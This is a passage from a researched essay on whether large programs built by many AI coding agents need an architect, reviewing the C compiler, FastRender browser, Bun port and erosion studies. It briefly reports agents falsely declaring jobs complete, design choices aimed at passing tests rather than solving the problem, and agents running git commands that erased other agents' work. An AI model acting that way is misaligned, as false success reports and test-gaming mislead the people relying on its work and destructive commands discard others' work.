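*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille et al., 2026) separates architecture from implementation, as Brooks did, but its architect also sets the program's internal structure. The architect writes a skeleton containing the modules, data types, and the name and inputs of every function, often with a statement of what each function must guarantee. An agent then writes the code inside the functions.

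Golatkar and colleagues argue mathematically that visible boundaries make a program much easier to check with tests. In their example, a program has 20 stages, and each stage reads one new bit and one bit from the stage before it, then passes one bit on. A stage has only four possible inputs, so if the tester can reach each stage directly, 80 tests cover every case. If the tester can see only the final output, a mistake may show up for just one of 2²⁰ inputs, or about one in a million. They constructed this example as a worst case, but it illustrates the same point as Simon's safe with its clicking dials.

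They divide the tests a program needs into those that check each component separately and those that check whether the components fit together. If every component has a complete contract and meets it, the second kind is unnecessary, and separate agents could build all the components at once. But as with design rules, the architect still has to think of everything the contracts must cover, including the clinic's time zone.

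In the experiments, agents rebuilt programs from different kinds of specification. On a benchmark of 13 Python libraries, they passed 29% of the tests with only a description of the task and 74% with the best structural specification. On another benchmark, of 35 problems, the pass rate rose from 72% to 89%. Examples and tests of the program's outward behaviour added at most about nine percentage points. With a detailed skeleton, a small model came within eight points of a much larger model's best results. It did so at between a fifteenth and a twenty-sixth of the cost, excluding the cost of writing the skeleton. Adding more detail lowered the scores, especially for small models.

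Golatkar and colleagues made each skeleton from a finished program that passed the tests. An architect starting from scratch would produce a worse skeleton, so the gains are probably an upper limit. The researchers also gave each program to one agent, so they have not tested whether several agents could fill in a skeleton together.

*What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) separates the parts further. It builds a program from the concepts that Jackson describes, and no concept may call another or read its data. All connections go into separate short rules of the form "when this happens, and these conditions hold, do that". In the clinic, one rule would free an appointment slot when fifteen minutes have passed since its start and the patient has not checked in.

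This is the pattern behind the article-publishing application in which a language model had more trouble with the connecting rules than with the concepts. The model saw only one concept at a time as it wrote them. When writing the rules, it saw the specifications of all the concepts but none of their code. One rule it missed at first was that only a comment's author may delete the comment. The standard tests didn't check this, and Meng and Jackson found the omission through their own tests.

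This is information hiding in both senses, because the model could not depend on code it never saw. Meng and Jackson found that, in three ordinary versions of the same application, the programmers often broke their own rules about which parts could use which. But without a measured comparison, the case for the pattern still rests mostly on reasoning.

### Who supplied the overview?

All of these methods start from a description of how the parts relate:

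| Method | What it needs in advance | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Coder | The files and their dependencies | A language model that read all the requirements |
| NP-Bench's planner | The files each task changes and the interfaces it uses | Muku, by hand |
| Claim Plane | The edits each agent expects to make | A language model, one feature at a time |
| Skeleton Coding | The modules, functions and their contracts | A finished program |
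| Meng and Jackson's pattern | The concepts and the rules that connect them | The researchers chose the concepts, and a model that saw every specification wrote the rules |

Co-Coder is the best evidence that software can produce this overview automatically. One model writes the blueprint, a model acting as judge scores it out of ten, and the first model revises it if the score is below seven. But the requirements included diagrams of the program's classes, so someone had already designed part of the architecture. Many of the projects are also well-known libraries, such as Flask and TinyDB, whose structure was probably in the model's training data. Yang and colleagues don't report how well the blueprints matched the real dependencies.

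Muku proposes deriving the lists of files from a map of how the existing code fits together, but does not implement this. Claim Plane's results suggest that it is fairly easy to predict which files an agent will change, but not which lines. Two features often affect the same file, so a list of files alone would make agents wait unnecessarily.

Golatkar and colleagues let an agent write and maintain its own skeleton while it repaired a program over eight rounds. It consulted the original program 32% less often than an agent without a skeleton, but ended with a similar error rate. The task differed from the one in the main experiments, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that much of the benefit of a ready-made skeleton comes from the good decisions already in it, which an agent doesn't get merely by writing down its own.

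Claim Plane comes closest to working without anyone who understands the whole, because a program compares the agents' declarations, and the comparison doesn't require understanding either feature. But the program can only compare what the declarations mention. The clinic's two agents would have declared different files and been allowed to work at the same time, unless both had listed the format of the start time as something their work depended on.

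## What do large programs built by many AI agents show?

In 2026, groups of AI agents produced programs far larger than the ones in these experiments. Three of them seem to show that a large design can do without an architect:

| Program | Agents at one time | Time | Size | Who chose the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | 100,000 lines | Each agent for itself |
| Web browser | About 2,000 at the peak | A week for the longest run | Over a million lines | A hierarchy of planning agents |
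| Port of Bun | About 64 at the peak | 11 days | 535,496 lines to translate | One engineer |

The main account of each project comes from someone at Anthropic or Cursor, which sell the AI tools involved. But all three programs are public, and outsiders have looked at them in varying detail.

### A compiler without an orchestrator

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler that turns C programs into machine code. They wrote it from scratch in the programming language Rust. Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

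Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It began each session with no memory of earlier ones, read the notes left from them, and usually picked the most obvious next problem. To claim a task, the agent added a small text file to a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted only the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged its work with everyone else's and deleted the file. These files stopped two agents from doing the same task, but they contained no information about how the tasks fitted together.

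That was enough while many tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different small program, such as the database SQLite, to compile.

The Linux kernel was different because it was effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the extra agents didn't help.

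Carlini divided the job again by using GCC, an established compiler that can already build the kernel. His new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not causing the failure. If it failed, the program could switch some of the selected files to GCC and try again. For example, if one of 128 selected files is causing the failure, the program can find it in seven tries by halving the number of candidates each time. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files.

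Carlini's method let the agents test parts of the problem separately, much as clicking dials would let someone open Simon's safe one dial at a time. Some pairs of files still failed together although each worked alone, like the two halves of the clinic's system, and finding them took a further search. The method also needed a finished compiler to compare with, and shared rules for how compiled files call each other, so that files from two compilers could work together. Carlini devised the method himself after the agents got stuck.

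Carlini gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, because language models often rewrite functions that a program already has. Another criticised the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer and improved the program's structure. This work is part of an architect's job, although he doesn't say whether the agent could refuse other agents' changes.

Near the end, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks, but when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and fixes still often broke old ones. One limitation that remained was the 16-bit code an x86 computer needs to start Linux. The compiler's output for this step was more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32, so the compiler uses GCC instead. Strong coupling would make new features break old ones, but Carlini didn't report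 what caused the breakage.

### Where the compiler's design came from

Carlini specified only part of the architecture. He asked for a compiler that could support several kinds of processor and that used SSA, a standard intermediate form in which each variable is assigned a value only once. He didn't explain how to build either.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found that the first major commit set out almost all of the basic architecture. One agent probably wrote that commit in one session. If so, the 16 agents divided up the work of implementing a design that one agent had already settled.

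That agent didn't have to invent much, either. Lattner compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." He found the classic structure taught in university courses, with several ideas any LLVM developer would recognise. He thought the agents had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. They had no internet access, but according to Lattner, both programs are in the training data.

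Still, he was impressed that the agents had kept a coherent structure across many subsystems. His main criticism was that several design choices seemed meant to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its tests, and thought its reported bugs supported this.

Like the later builders at Reims, the sixteen agents kept to a plan they hadn't drawn up. The project is good evidence that agents can extend a well-known design without an orchestrator, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have agreed on a design without one.

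### Cursor's flat team

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a much larger project under its engineer Wilson Lin. He chose a web browser because it has many subsystems that must work together. A single agent soon lost track of the job and kept announcing that it had succeeded.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin described giving a group of agents equal status and having them coordinate through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Lin then removed the locks and had the system reject any change based on an out-of-date copy of the file. This worked better but exposed a worse problem: the agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and took no responsibility for the browser as a whole.

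Carlini's agents also had no hierarchy, and they did well. His locks were simpler, since each task had its own file and git enforced the locks, and he used a newer model. But the main difference may be that his tests had already divided most of the work into small pieces, so no agent had to take on a big one. The agents also got stuck when they reached the kernel, which was one big task. Both projects fit the view that equal agents can share out work that is already divided, but have trouble dividing it themselves.

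### Planners and workers

Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes how Cursor arrived at a better arrangement of agents. At first, one agent planned, a second carried out the plan with the help of workers, and a third judged the result. This was too rigid, because all the agents had to wait for the slowest worker. Next, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged all the work. It had too many duties, so it began to stop work at random or declare the job complete when it wasn't.

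In the final arrangement, a root planner is responsible for the entire browser and writes no code. When part of the job is big enough, it puts a subplanner in full charge of that part, and subplanners can appoint their own. Workers carry out single tasks on their own copies of the code and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it reports any concerns and departures from the instructions to the planner that set the task.

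The root planner is an orchestrator in the position that Brooks wanted for a chief architect, with other architects under it, but it has less control than his architect. Lin had added an integrator, an agent that checked all the work before it went into the shared code, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour, which would have left the integrator 3.6 seconds for each. Without the integrator, the root planner decided what to ask for, but nobody checked every change against the design.

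Lin also allowed small errors into the shared code. When every commit had to be perfect, one typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. When he tolerated some errors, he found that they appeared and disappeared at a steady rate.

The agents had a lot of help with the design. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Lin said that the project included copies of the published web standards and that comments in the code often referred to them. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration in which nine planners worked on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Several of their areas, such as "cascade layers" and "custom properties", are named features of CSS, so the standards seem to have shaped the division of work. Cursor's staff made the top-level division by splitting the browser into several sets of instructions,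 and they ran each set on its own machine.

Some decisions were no planner's responsibility. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, rather than wait for other agents to finish the browser's own, so the browser then contained two engines.

### How good was the browser?

Cursor announced the browser, FastRender, in January 2026, and critics soon complained that they couldn't build it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), a post on emsh.cat, pointed to failed automatic checks and reports of dozens of compiler errors. Lin's tolerance for errors may partly explain this, since a copy taken at any moment could be broken. He later recommended keeping a separate, repaired version for release.

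Within a few days of the announcement, Cursor added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser, as he reports in a note on *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and his own blog were readable, but with obvious mistakes such as a huge plus sign floating near a button. Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it.

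The browser could display pages, but its code was hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the company rates. It also gave the architecture 2.1 out of 5 and described its parts as tightly coupled. Low scores are not surprising, since Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment. Without a comparable browser from a team that kept its integrator, we also can't tell whether removing the integrator lowered the code's quality.

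Later that month, Willison reported that one engineer with one agent had produced "a very solid basic renderer" in three days and 20,000 lines. The two projects are only roughly comparable, because FastRender was an attempt to implement far more of the web standards. Still, the result suggests that a basic browser doesn't require thousands of agents or a million lines of code.

### The same database in far less code

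Cursor later rebuilt its system and tested the old and new versions on the same job. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, both had to write the database SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without access to its source code, its tests or the internet. The agents didn't know that Cursor would grade the result with a test suite of millions of queries.

The old system's biggest coordination failure was "split-brain design", in which two planners with no information about each other build the same thing in different ways. In one run it produced 54 packages, including three for SQL, the database query language. Lin's team paused that run in under two hours, after more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The new system settled on nine packages early in its run and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

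Under the new rules, planners must make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts they delegate will decide the same question. A planner for the clinic would therefore have to choose the time zone before assigning bookings and no-shows, but it could do so only if it realised there was a choice to make. If planners still contradict each other, another agent reconciles their written decisions.

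With one combination of models, both systems eventually passed the whole test suite, but the old one wrote a database engine of 64,305 lines, more than six times as long as the new one's 9,908. Passing the tests therefore reveals little about a program's design. Lin's team had also changed the version control and reviewing, among other things, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rule about design decisions contributed.

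The team also changed its mind about merging. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves. According to the later post, they handle them badly, usually by overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. The new system restores part of the integrator's job by giving conflicts to a neutral agent.

The cheapest of the four main runs cost $1,339 and used a strong model to plan and a cheaper one to write the code. Using a strong model for both jobs cost $10,565. Both runs eventually passed every test, so the design decisions may need a much more capable model than the rest of the work.

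### Translating half a million lines

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner described translating the whole program with Claude in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows. The translation cost around $165,000, and he thought three engineers would have needed a year to do it. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

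Sumner decided to keep Bun's architecture and have agents translate each of its 1,448 Zig files into a matching Rust file, using the original as the specification. This avoids most of the problems that made pairs of agents fail in the experiments, because the old program's parts are already consistent with each other. If the clinic had an old booking system that used universal time throughout, two agents could each translate half of it faithfully without discussing time zones.

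Rust requires programmers to state things about memory that Zig leaves unstated, so the old code didn't settle every question. Sumner dealt with these questions before dividing the work. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of stored data had to last and recorded this in a table for the other agents. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. Two further agents reviewed every translation for mistakes.

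The agents still interfered with each other's work at first. About two minutes into the full run, some started using git commands that set aside or erased other agents' unfinished work. Sumner had the workflow forbid such commands, and split the agents among four copies of the code.

One part of the job did require new architecture. The Zig program was a single unit whose files could depend on each other in loops. Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 Rust packages, which can't have loops between them. He had tried to untangle the code beforehand, but hadn't gone far enough. Agents in one workflow decided where the code in the loops should go and wrote down their decisions, and agents in another moved it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed package by package. The agents thus helped to redraw module boundaries in a large program, with a working version to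 study, as Mozilla's redesigners had.

Bun also had a thorough test suite, which worked on the new version without translation because it was written in TypeScript. All 60,624 tests on Linux passed before Sumner merged the new version, but 19 known faults still got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Such code was translated correctly word for word, just as both of the clinic's agents were right to write 15:00. In one case, the code placed an instruction inside a certain kind of check. Zig always runs that instruction, while the Rust equivalent drops the whole check from the released program. The instruction was necessary, so a feature for updating web pages during development sometimes broke.

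Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Bun port since June 2026, and Willison confirmed in July that his copy contained the new version. This everyday use makes Bun the strongest of the three results. Bun also had the clearest architect, because Sumner had designed the original, made the main decisions about the port and supervised it throughout.

### What the agents did not have to invent

Bun's agents inherited a complete internal structure, and the compiler's agents had a textbook one. The browser's agents had standards that define how a page should behave but leave much of the browser's internal structure open. The projects that started with more structure had better results. Bun is in production, the compiler works but is hard to extend, and the browser got a poor rating for its architecture. Three projects are too few to establish a pattern, especially as Bun also had a newer model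 and closer supervision. But if agents could easily work out a good structure themselves, the browser's architecture should have been better.

The tests were also partly inherited. Each test records someone's decision about what the program should do, so a large suite can replace much discussion. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

The results are still just as useful to a company that wants a familiar kind of program. Human programmers borrow designs too, as Torvalds did from Unix. But a borrowed design had architects, even if they finished their work decades ago, so these projects don't show that a large system can do without an architect.

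A better test would be a large program with no predecessor to copy and no standard that lists its parts. No group of agents seems to have built one as of October 2026. One of the largest recent candidates, Amazon's official emulator for its cloud services, imitates services that already exist, so its agents could look at those to find out how it should behave. The emulator lets programmers test against a copy of the services on their own computers. Willison reported that a huge group of agents made 29,684 commits to it in three weeks.

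New kinds of program are also harder to delegate to agents. Lattner noted that "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist". Someone has to decide what the program should do before anyone can write the tests, and those decisions include much of the design.

The nearest thing to evidence may be Cursor's first browser, which displayed pages without running JavaScript. According to Lin, the agents settled on an architecture "unfit to evolve into a full browser", and he blamed his own instructions. In a later run, with more detailed instructions, the agents divided the program into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken at first, but within a few days they had it close to working again. The agents were evidently able to carry out a major restructuring, but Lin doesn't say whether they or the people at Cursor decided it was needed.

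## Does a design hold together as AI agents keep changing it?

Two programs can pass the same tests even though one has a much better design, as Cursor's two databases did. The difference appears when somebody has to change them. Lin found out that the first browser had the wrong architecture only when his team wanted it to do more. Parnas compared his two index programs by counting the modules that each change would affect. People keep changing a program for years while it is in use, and often they didn't design it.

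### The compiler that changed hands

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and documents are secondary. A programmer with the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to fit in something new.

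His main evidence was a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend for a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the annotated code, full documentation and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that didn't use the compiler's existing facilities, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. These additions would have ruined the design. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

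Naur's explanation was that there are usually many correct ways to make a change, but only some fit the design. To choose well, a programmer has to see which existing part the new requirement resembles. Suppose the clinic wants to free the slots of patients who cancel by text message. This resembles what already happens when patients don't turn up, so the two should share code. A programmer who misses the resemblance will write separate code, which will pass its tests. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture such resemblances, just as none can capture what makes two faces alike.

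He concluded that a program dies when the team with its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch. By that standard, an agent with no memory of earlier sessions starts each session with a dead program.

Naur's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. Group B missed something that was in the documents, so the case shows that a capable team failed to absorb a written design, not that the design couldn't be written down. A shorter document might have worked better, as the A-7E module guide apparently did for newcomers. Programmers can also learn more from code than Naur allowed. The essay *Holding A Theory*, by codepoetics, describes first taking him to mean that a program "bears out" its theory in its own structure, then realizing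 on rereading that he meant something that exists only in programmers' minds. If all the clinic's code frees slots through one clearly named function, the next programmer can see most of what the designer had in mind. But unless somebody added a note, that programmer can't tell from the code that the staff tried a ten-minute limit first and patients complained.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to language models. They can recognise resemblances that nobody has written down as rules, so Naur's point about rules doesn't show that a model can't form a theory of a program. They also read much faster than group B could. But an agent without memory has to form its theory again in each session, which is a harder problem. Naur warned that a rebuilt theory may differ from the original, so different sessions could apply slightly different theories to the same program.

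### How can anyone measure erosion?

Architecture erosion is the growing gap between a system's intended structure and its actual structure in code. Suppose the clinic's architect decides that only the booking module may read stored appointment times. An agent adding reminders reads the times directly from the database because that is quicker, and the reminders work. A year later, somebody changes how the booking module stores times, and patients get their reminders at the wrong hour.

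*Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (Storck, Eisenreich and Wagner, 2026) lists some common reasons a design stops holding together, all of which predate AI agents. Teams lose track of their original decisions, experienced people leave, and new requirements call for workarounds.

Measuring the gap directly requires a record of the intended structure, which many projects lack. The code can't serve as that record because it also contains the workarounds. Storck and colleagues used a language model to try to recover the intended design of two industrial projects from old task descriptions. Three practitioners from the projects found the diagrams mostly accurate, but the diagrams included plans that nobody had carried out and left out anything people had built without describing it.

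Most researchers therefore measure symptoms. For *Architectural Degradation*, Ahmad, Su and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 studies and other publications and counted 357 metrics, of which structural ones were the most common. They found much less agreement on how to repair a degraded design than on how to detect one. The main studies of AI agents measure three different symptoms: complicated functions, bad dependencies between modules, and violations of written rules.

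### Agents that extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs and then extend them step by step. The benchmark has 36 problems of three to eight steps each, for a total of 196 steps. At each step after the first, the agent receives a new specification and the code from the previous step, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and build on it in later steps.

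In one problem, the agent writes a code search tool that at first handles only Python. Later steps add two more languages, then searches based on the code's structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the first version has a lot to rewrite.

None of the 15 models in the main comparison solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of steps, or 28.1% if tests carried over from earlier steps are excluded. So at nearly half the steps where the new features worked, something older was broken. Carlini's compiler agents also broke existing features while adding new ones near the end of their project.

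Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion through the complexity of each function. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decisions it makes plus one. They weight this by length:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, where a function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its line count. Suppose a program has three functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each, and one with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines. The small functions have a mass of 16 each and the large one has 72, so erosion is 72/120, or 60%. If an agent keeps adding special cases to the large function until it has a complexity of 18 and 64 lines, erosion rises to 75%. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates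 or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240. It had replaced a standard tool for reading the user's options with its own code, which repeated nearly the same instructions for each of seven options.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects at up to 30 points in their history. They also gave some agents extra instructions. In one version, they told the agent to avoid habits such as very large functions and needless checks, and in another, they told it to plan before coding.

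| | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, average | 34% | 19% | – |
| Agents, average | 68% | 44% | – |
| GPT 5.5, basic instructions | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT 5.5, told to avoid bad habits | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5, told to plan first | 29% | 25% | 8.2% |

Erosion also grew five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the open-source projects. But each step in the benchmark adds a substantial feature, while the points in a project's history could be any distance apart. The open-source projects had survived long enough for people to maintain them, and no human programmers attempted the benchmark's problems. So the comparison is only a rough guide to whether people would have done better.

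The results for GPT 5.5 suggest that agents don't have to write such code. Given a paragraph of advice, GPT 5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the open-source average, although erosion usually still rose from step to step. Erosion also varied between models, falling from 73% with GPT 5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT 5.5 but rising from 70% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% with Claude Opus 4.7.

It is less clear that this kind of erosion does harm. GPT 5.5 passed fewer steps when it wrote tidier code. Across the benchmark, the correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next step was practically zero (−0.018). Erosion was associated with a slightly higher cost at the next step (0.17), but the number of lines predicted cost much better (0.50). As the problems went on, the share of steps at which agents passed the core tests fell from 65% to 36%, but later requirements may simply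 have been harder. To find out whether erosion contributed to the fall, Orlanski and colleagues would have needed to give some agents a clean version of the program halfway through.

This also isn't quite architecture erosion, because nobody compares the code with an intended design. An agent could reduce its score to zero by cutting a large function in half at an arbitrary point. The clinic's reminder code could also read the database directly without raising the score.

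### Java projects that adopted agents

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, studied the dependencies between larger parts of programs. They compared 74 open-source Java projects that had started using coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no traces of agents when chosen. The traces they looked for were instruction files for agents and commits that named an agent as co-author. For each project, they examined monthly copies of the code from six months before adoption to six months after.

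The comparison is between the two groups' growth rates. If the adopters' code grew by 20% and the other projects' code grew by 7% over the same months, the remaining 12% or so would count as the effect of adoption. That estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. It is reassuring that they developed similarly before adoption, but a team might still adopt agents just as it begins a big expansion.

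A program called Arcan counted four structural faults:

- **Cyclic dependency.** Several parts depend on each other in a loop, as the clinic's bookings, no-shows and waiting list did.
- **Unstable dependency.** A part depends on another that is more likely to change than it is.
- **Hub-like dependency.** Many parts depend on one part, which itself depends on many others.
- **God component.** One part is far too big and does too many jobs.

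| | Estimated effect of adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | +1.1% | −8% to +11% |
| Lines of code | +12.8% | +4% to +22% |
| Faults per thousand lines | −6.7% | −11% to −2% |

The apparent improvement in the last row comes from the growth in code. A program with 100 faults in 50,000 lines has two per thousand lines. If it grows to 56,400 lines and gains one fault, it has about 1.8 per thousand, although nobody has repaired anything and the old loops still cause programmers the same trouble. Larsen and Moghaddam rightly warn against reading the lower density as better architecture.

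The number of faults is more informative, and it barely changed. This is moderately good news for agents, since they apparently added much code without tangling the modules further. But the interval includes increases of up to 11%, and six months is short for erosion, which took years in Naur's compiler. The total also mostly reflects loops, which average 333 per project, while each other kind of fault averages fewer than ten. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, though this could be chance because the researchers tested four kinds of fault. Arcan failed most often on the largest projects, where erosion might matter most.

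Code inside the modules fares worse. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), whose work Larsen and Moghaddam build on, studied 806 projects that adopted Cursor. Complexity rose by 41%, while warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30%, about as much as the amount of code. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them. They haven't tested this, but it would be less harmful than the reverse, because a team can rewrite a messy module without touching the rest if the boundaries hold.

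### Instructions for a worker with no memory

These Java projects already had a structure, and many of them also had instruction files for agents, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. An agent loads these files at the start of every session. Because agents don't remember earlier sessions, the files are the obvious place to record a design. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 3,602 such files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code.

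Most of the statements the researchers could check were about where things are, for example that the database code is in a particular folder. Of 41,090 such statements, an estimated 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the introductory files that the projects write for people. That difference is too small to mean much. When moving or deleting a folder made a statement false, the project corrected or removed the statement in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. The rest tended to stay wrong for months. But the researchers followed most statements for less than two months, so we know little about how long they stay accurate.

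The files were less reliable on rules about dependencies, which are closer to architecture. Ghimire and Damian could check 184 rules of the form "this part must not import that one". The code already broke at least 33 of them (18%) when they were written. One project banned a library from its business code, which used it in 107 places. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Many of these rules seem to describe the design a team hopes to reach.

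A new colleague who noticed the 107 exceptions would ask about them, but an agent has only the rule and 107 examples that contradict it. When a team is gradually removing a library, one sentence in the file could explain why the old code still uses it. Few files include such an explanation. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 22,854 popular projects in which 74% of the instructions for agents came without a reason.

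Once a rule existed, commits rarely broke it. Of 1,728 agent-assisted commits, 5 broke a rule, compared with 9 of 5,752 other commits. The agent-assisted rate is 1.8 times as high, but with only 14 violations the difference could easily be chance. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a reliable comparison would take about 54,000 commits. The low rates are also less impressive than they look, because many of these commits may have involved no temptation to break a rule.

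So a document can record part of a design accurately, at least for a few months, but it may not record enough. Only 115 of the 3,346 projects had even one dependency rule that the researchers could check. Accurate documentation may also not help much, since Group B's was presumably accurate too. Experiments on whether these files help agents give mixed results. In a study by Gloaguen and colleagues that Ghimire and Damian describe, agents followed explicit instructions well but gained nothing from overviews of the project. This suggests that a written rule can replace some of the designer's knowledge more easily than a description can, if somebody foresaw the need for the rule.

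### Are agents worse than people?

Human teams erode designs as well. Naur's compiler decayed under human programmers, and Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion, by their measure, rose in 53% of the open-source projects whose growth they could follow. Ghimire and Damian mention an industrial study in which teams had removed fewer than half of the known violations of their architecture after four months. Agents may therefore only speed up erosion by producing more code in less time. The Cursor figures partly fit this, because warnings grew about as fast as the code. But complexity grew faster than the code, which suggests that agents also write somewhat more complicated programs than the people they work with.

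Agents look much worse in the benchmark than in the Java study, perhaps because the conditions were so different. In the benchmark, an agent invented a structure and extended it without human oversight. In the Java projects, people had built the structure earlier and could still reject changes. Both results would make sense if agents are better at following an existing design than at creating one that lasts, as the compiler and browser projects also suggested. But the two studies measured different things, which could also explain the contrast.

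The biggest weakness in this evidence is what the studies measure. Erosion matters because it makes the next change slower or riskier, and none of the studies shows that their agents' code had that effect. Like propagation cost, the structural measures would not detect the clinic's time-zone mismatch. The studies so far provide fair evidence that agents left to themselves write increasingly untidy code, but little evidence of how much this damages a design.

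A direct test would start with programs that agents have extended several times. Experienced architects would reorganise a copy of each, using the existing tests to check that its behaviour hadn't changed. Fresh agents would then add the same features to both versions. If they succeeded equally often and at the same cost, untidiness would matter less to agents than it does to people. If they did much better with the reorganised copies, the difference in cost would show how much a team could afford to spend on keeping the design in order.

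## Who or what could hold the whole design?

A design stays coherent only if something preserves it from one change to the next. A person, a single AI system, or a document that every worker reads could do that. Perhaps nobody has to, if many workers can each think through a small part and together produce a good design without any of them seeing all of it.

### A human architect

Someone who has worked on a program for years remembers the reasons behind it, knows the people who use it, and can refuse a change. McKinney expects the most successful developers to be those who can hold a project's conceptual model in mind and judge what to leave out.

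Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, argues that conceptual integrity is much harder to maintain when a developer can think of a feature and have an agent build it in five minutes. When an odd idea took a week to build, most developers dropped it. Now, he says, "Your software grows little weird bumps in funny different directions." His interviewer, Claire Giordano, compared the result to the Winchester Mystery House, a mansion whose owner kept adding rooms for about 40 years.

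A person can also understand only a limited amount of code. According to Willison, a software engineer without agents produced 50 or 60 lines of production code on most days. Over a year of 220 working days, 50 lines a day adds up to 11,000 lines. An engineer whose agents produce 1,000 good lines a day has 220,000 lines to understand, twenty times as many. Willison says he can produce code a hundred times faster but can't keep track of a hundred times as much. He thinks companies still need teams so that several engineers can share the work of understanding the code.

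Sharing that work brings back Brooks's problem. If five engineers each understand a fifth of the program, none of them can tell whether a change to one part suits the other four. Somebody has to know how the parts fit together, but not all the code. The A-7E team described hundreds of modules in a guide of less than 30 pages. So the number of decisions that affect several modules limits a human architect, and a good division can make that number grow much more slowly than the code.

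### One AI system

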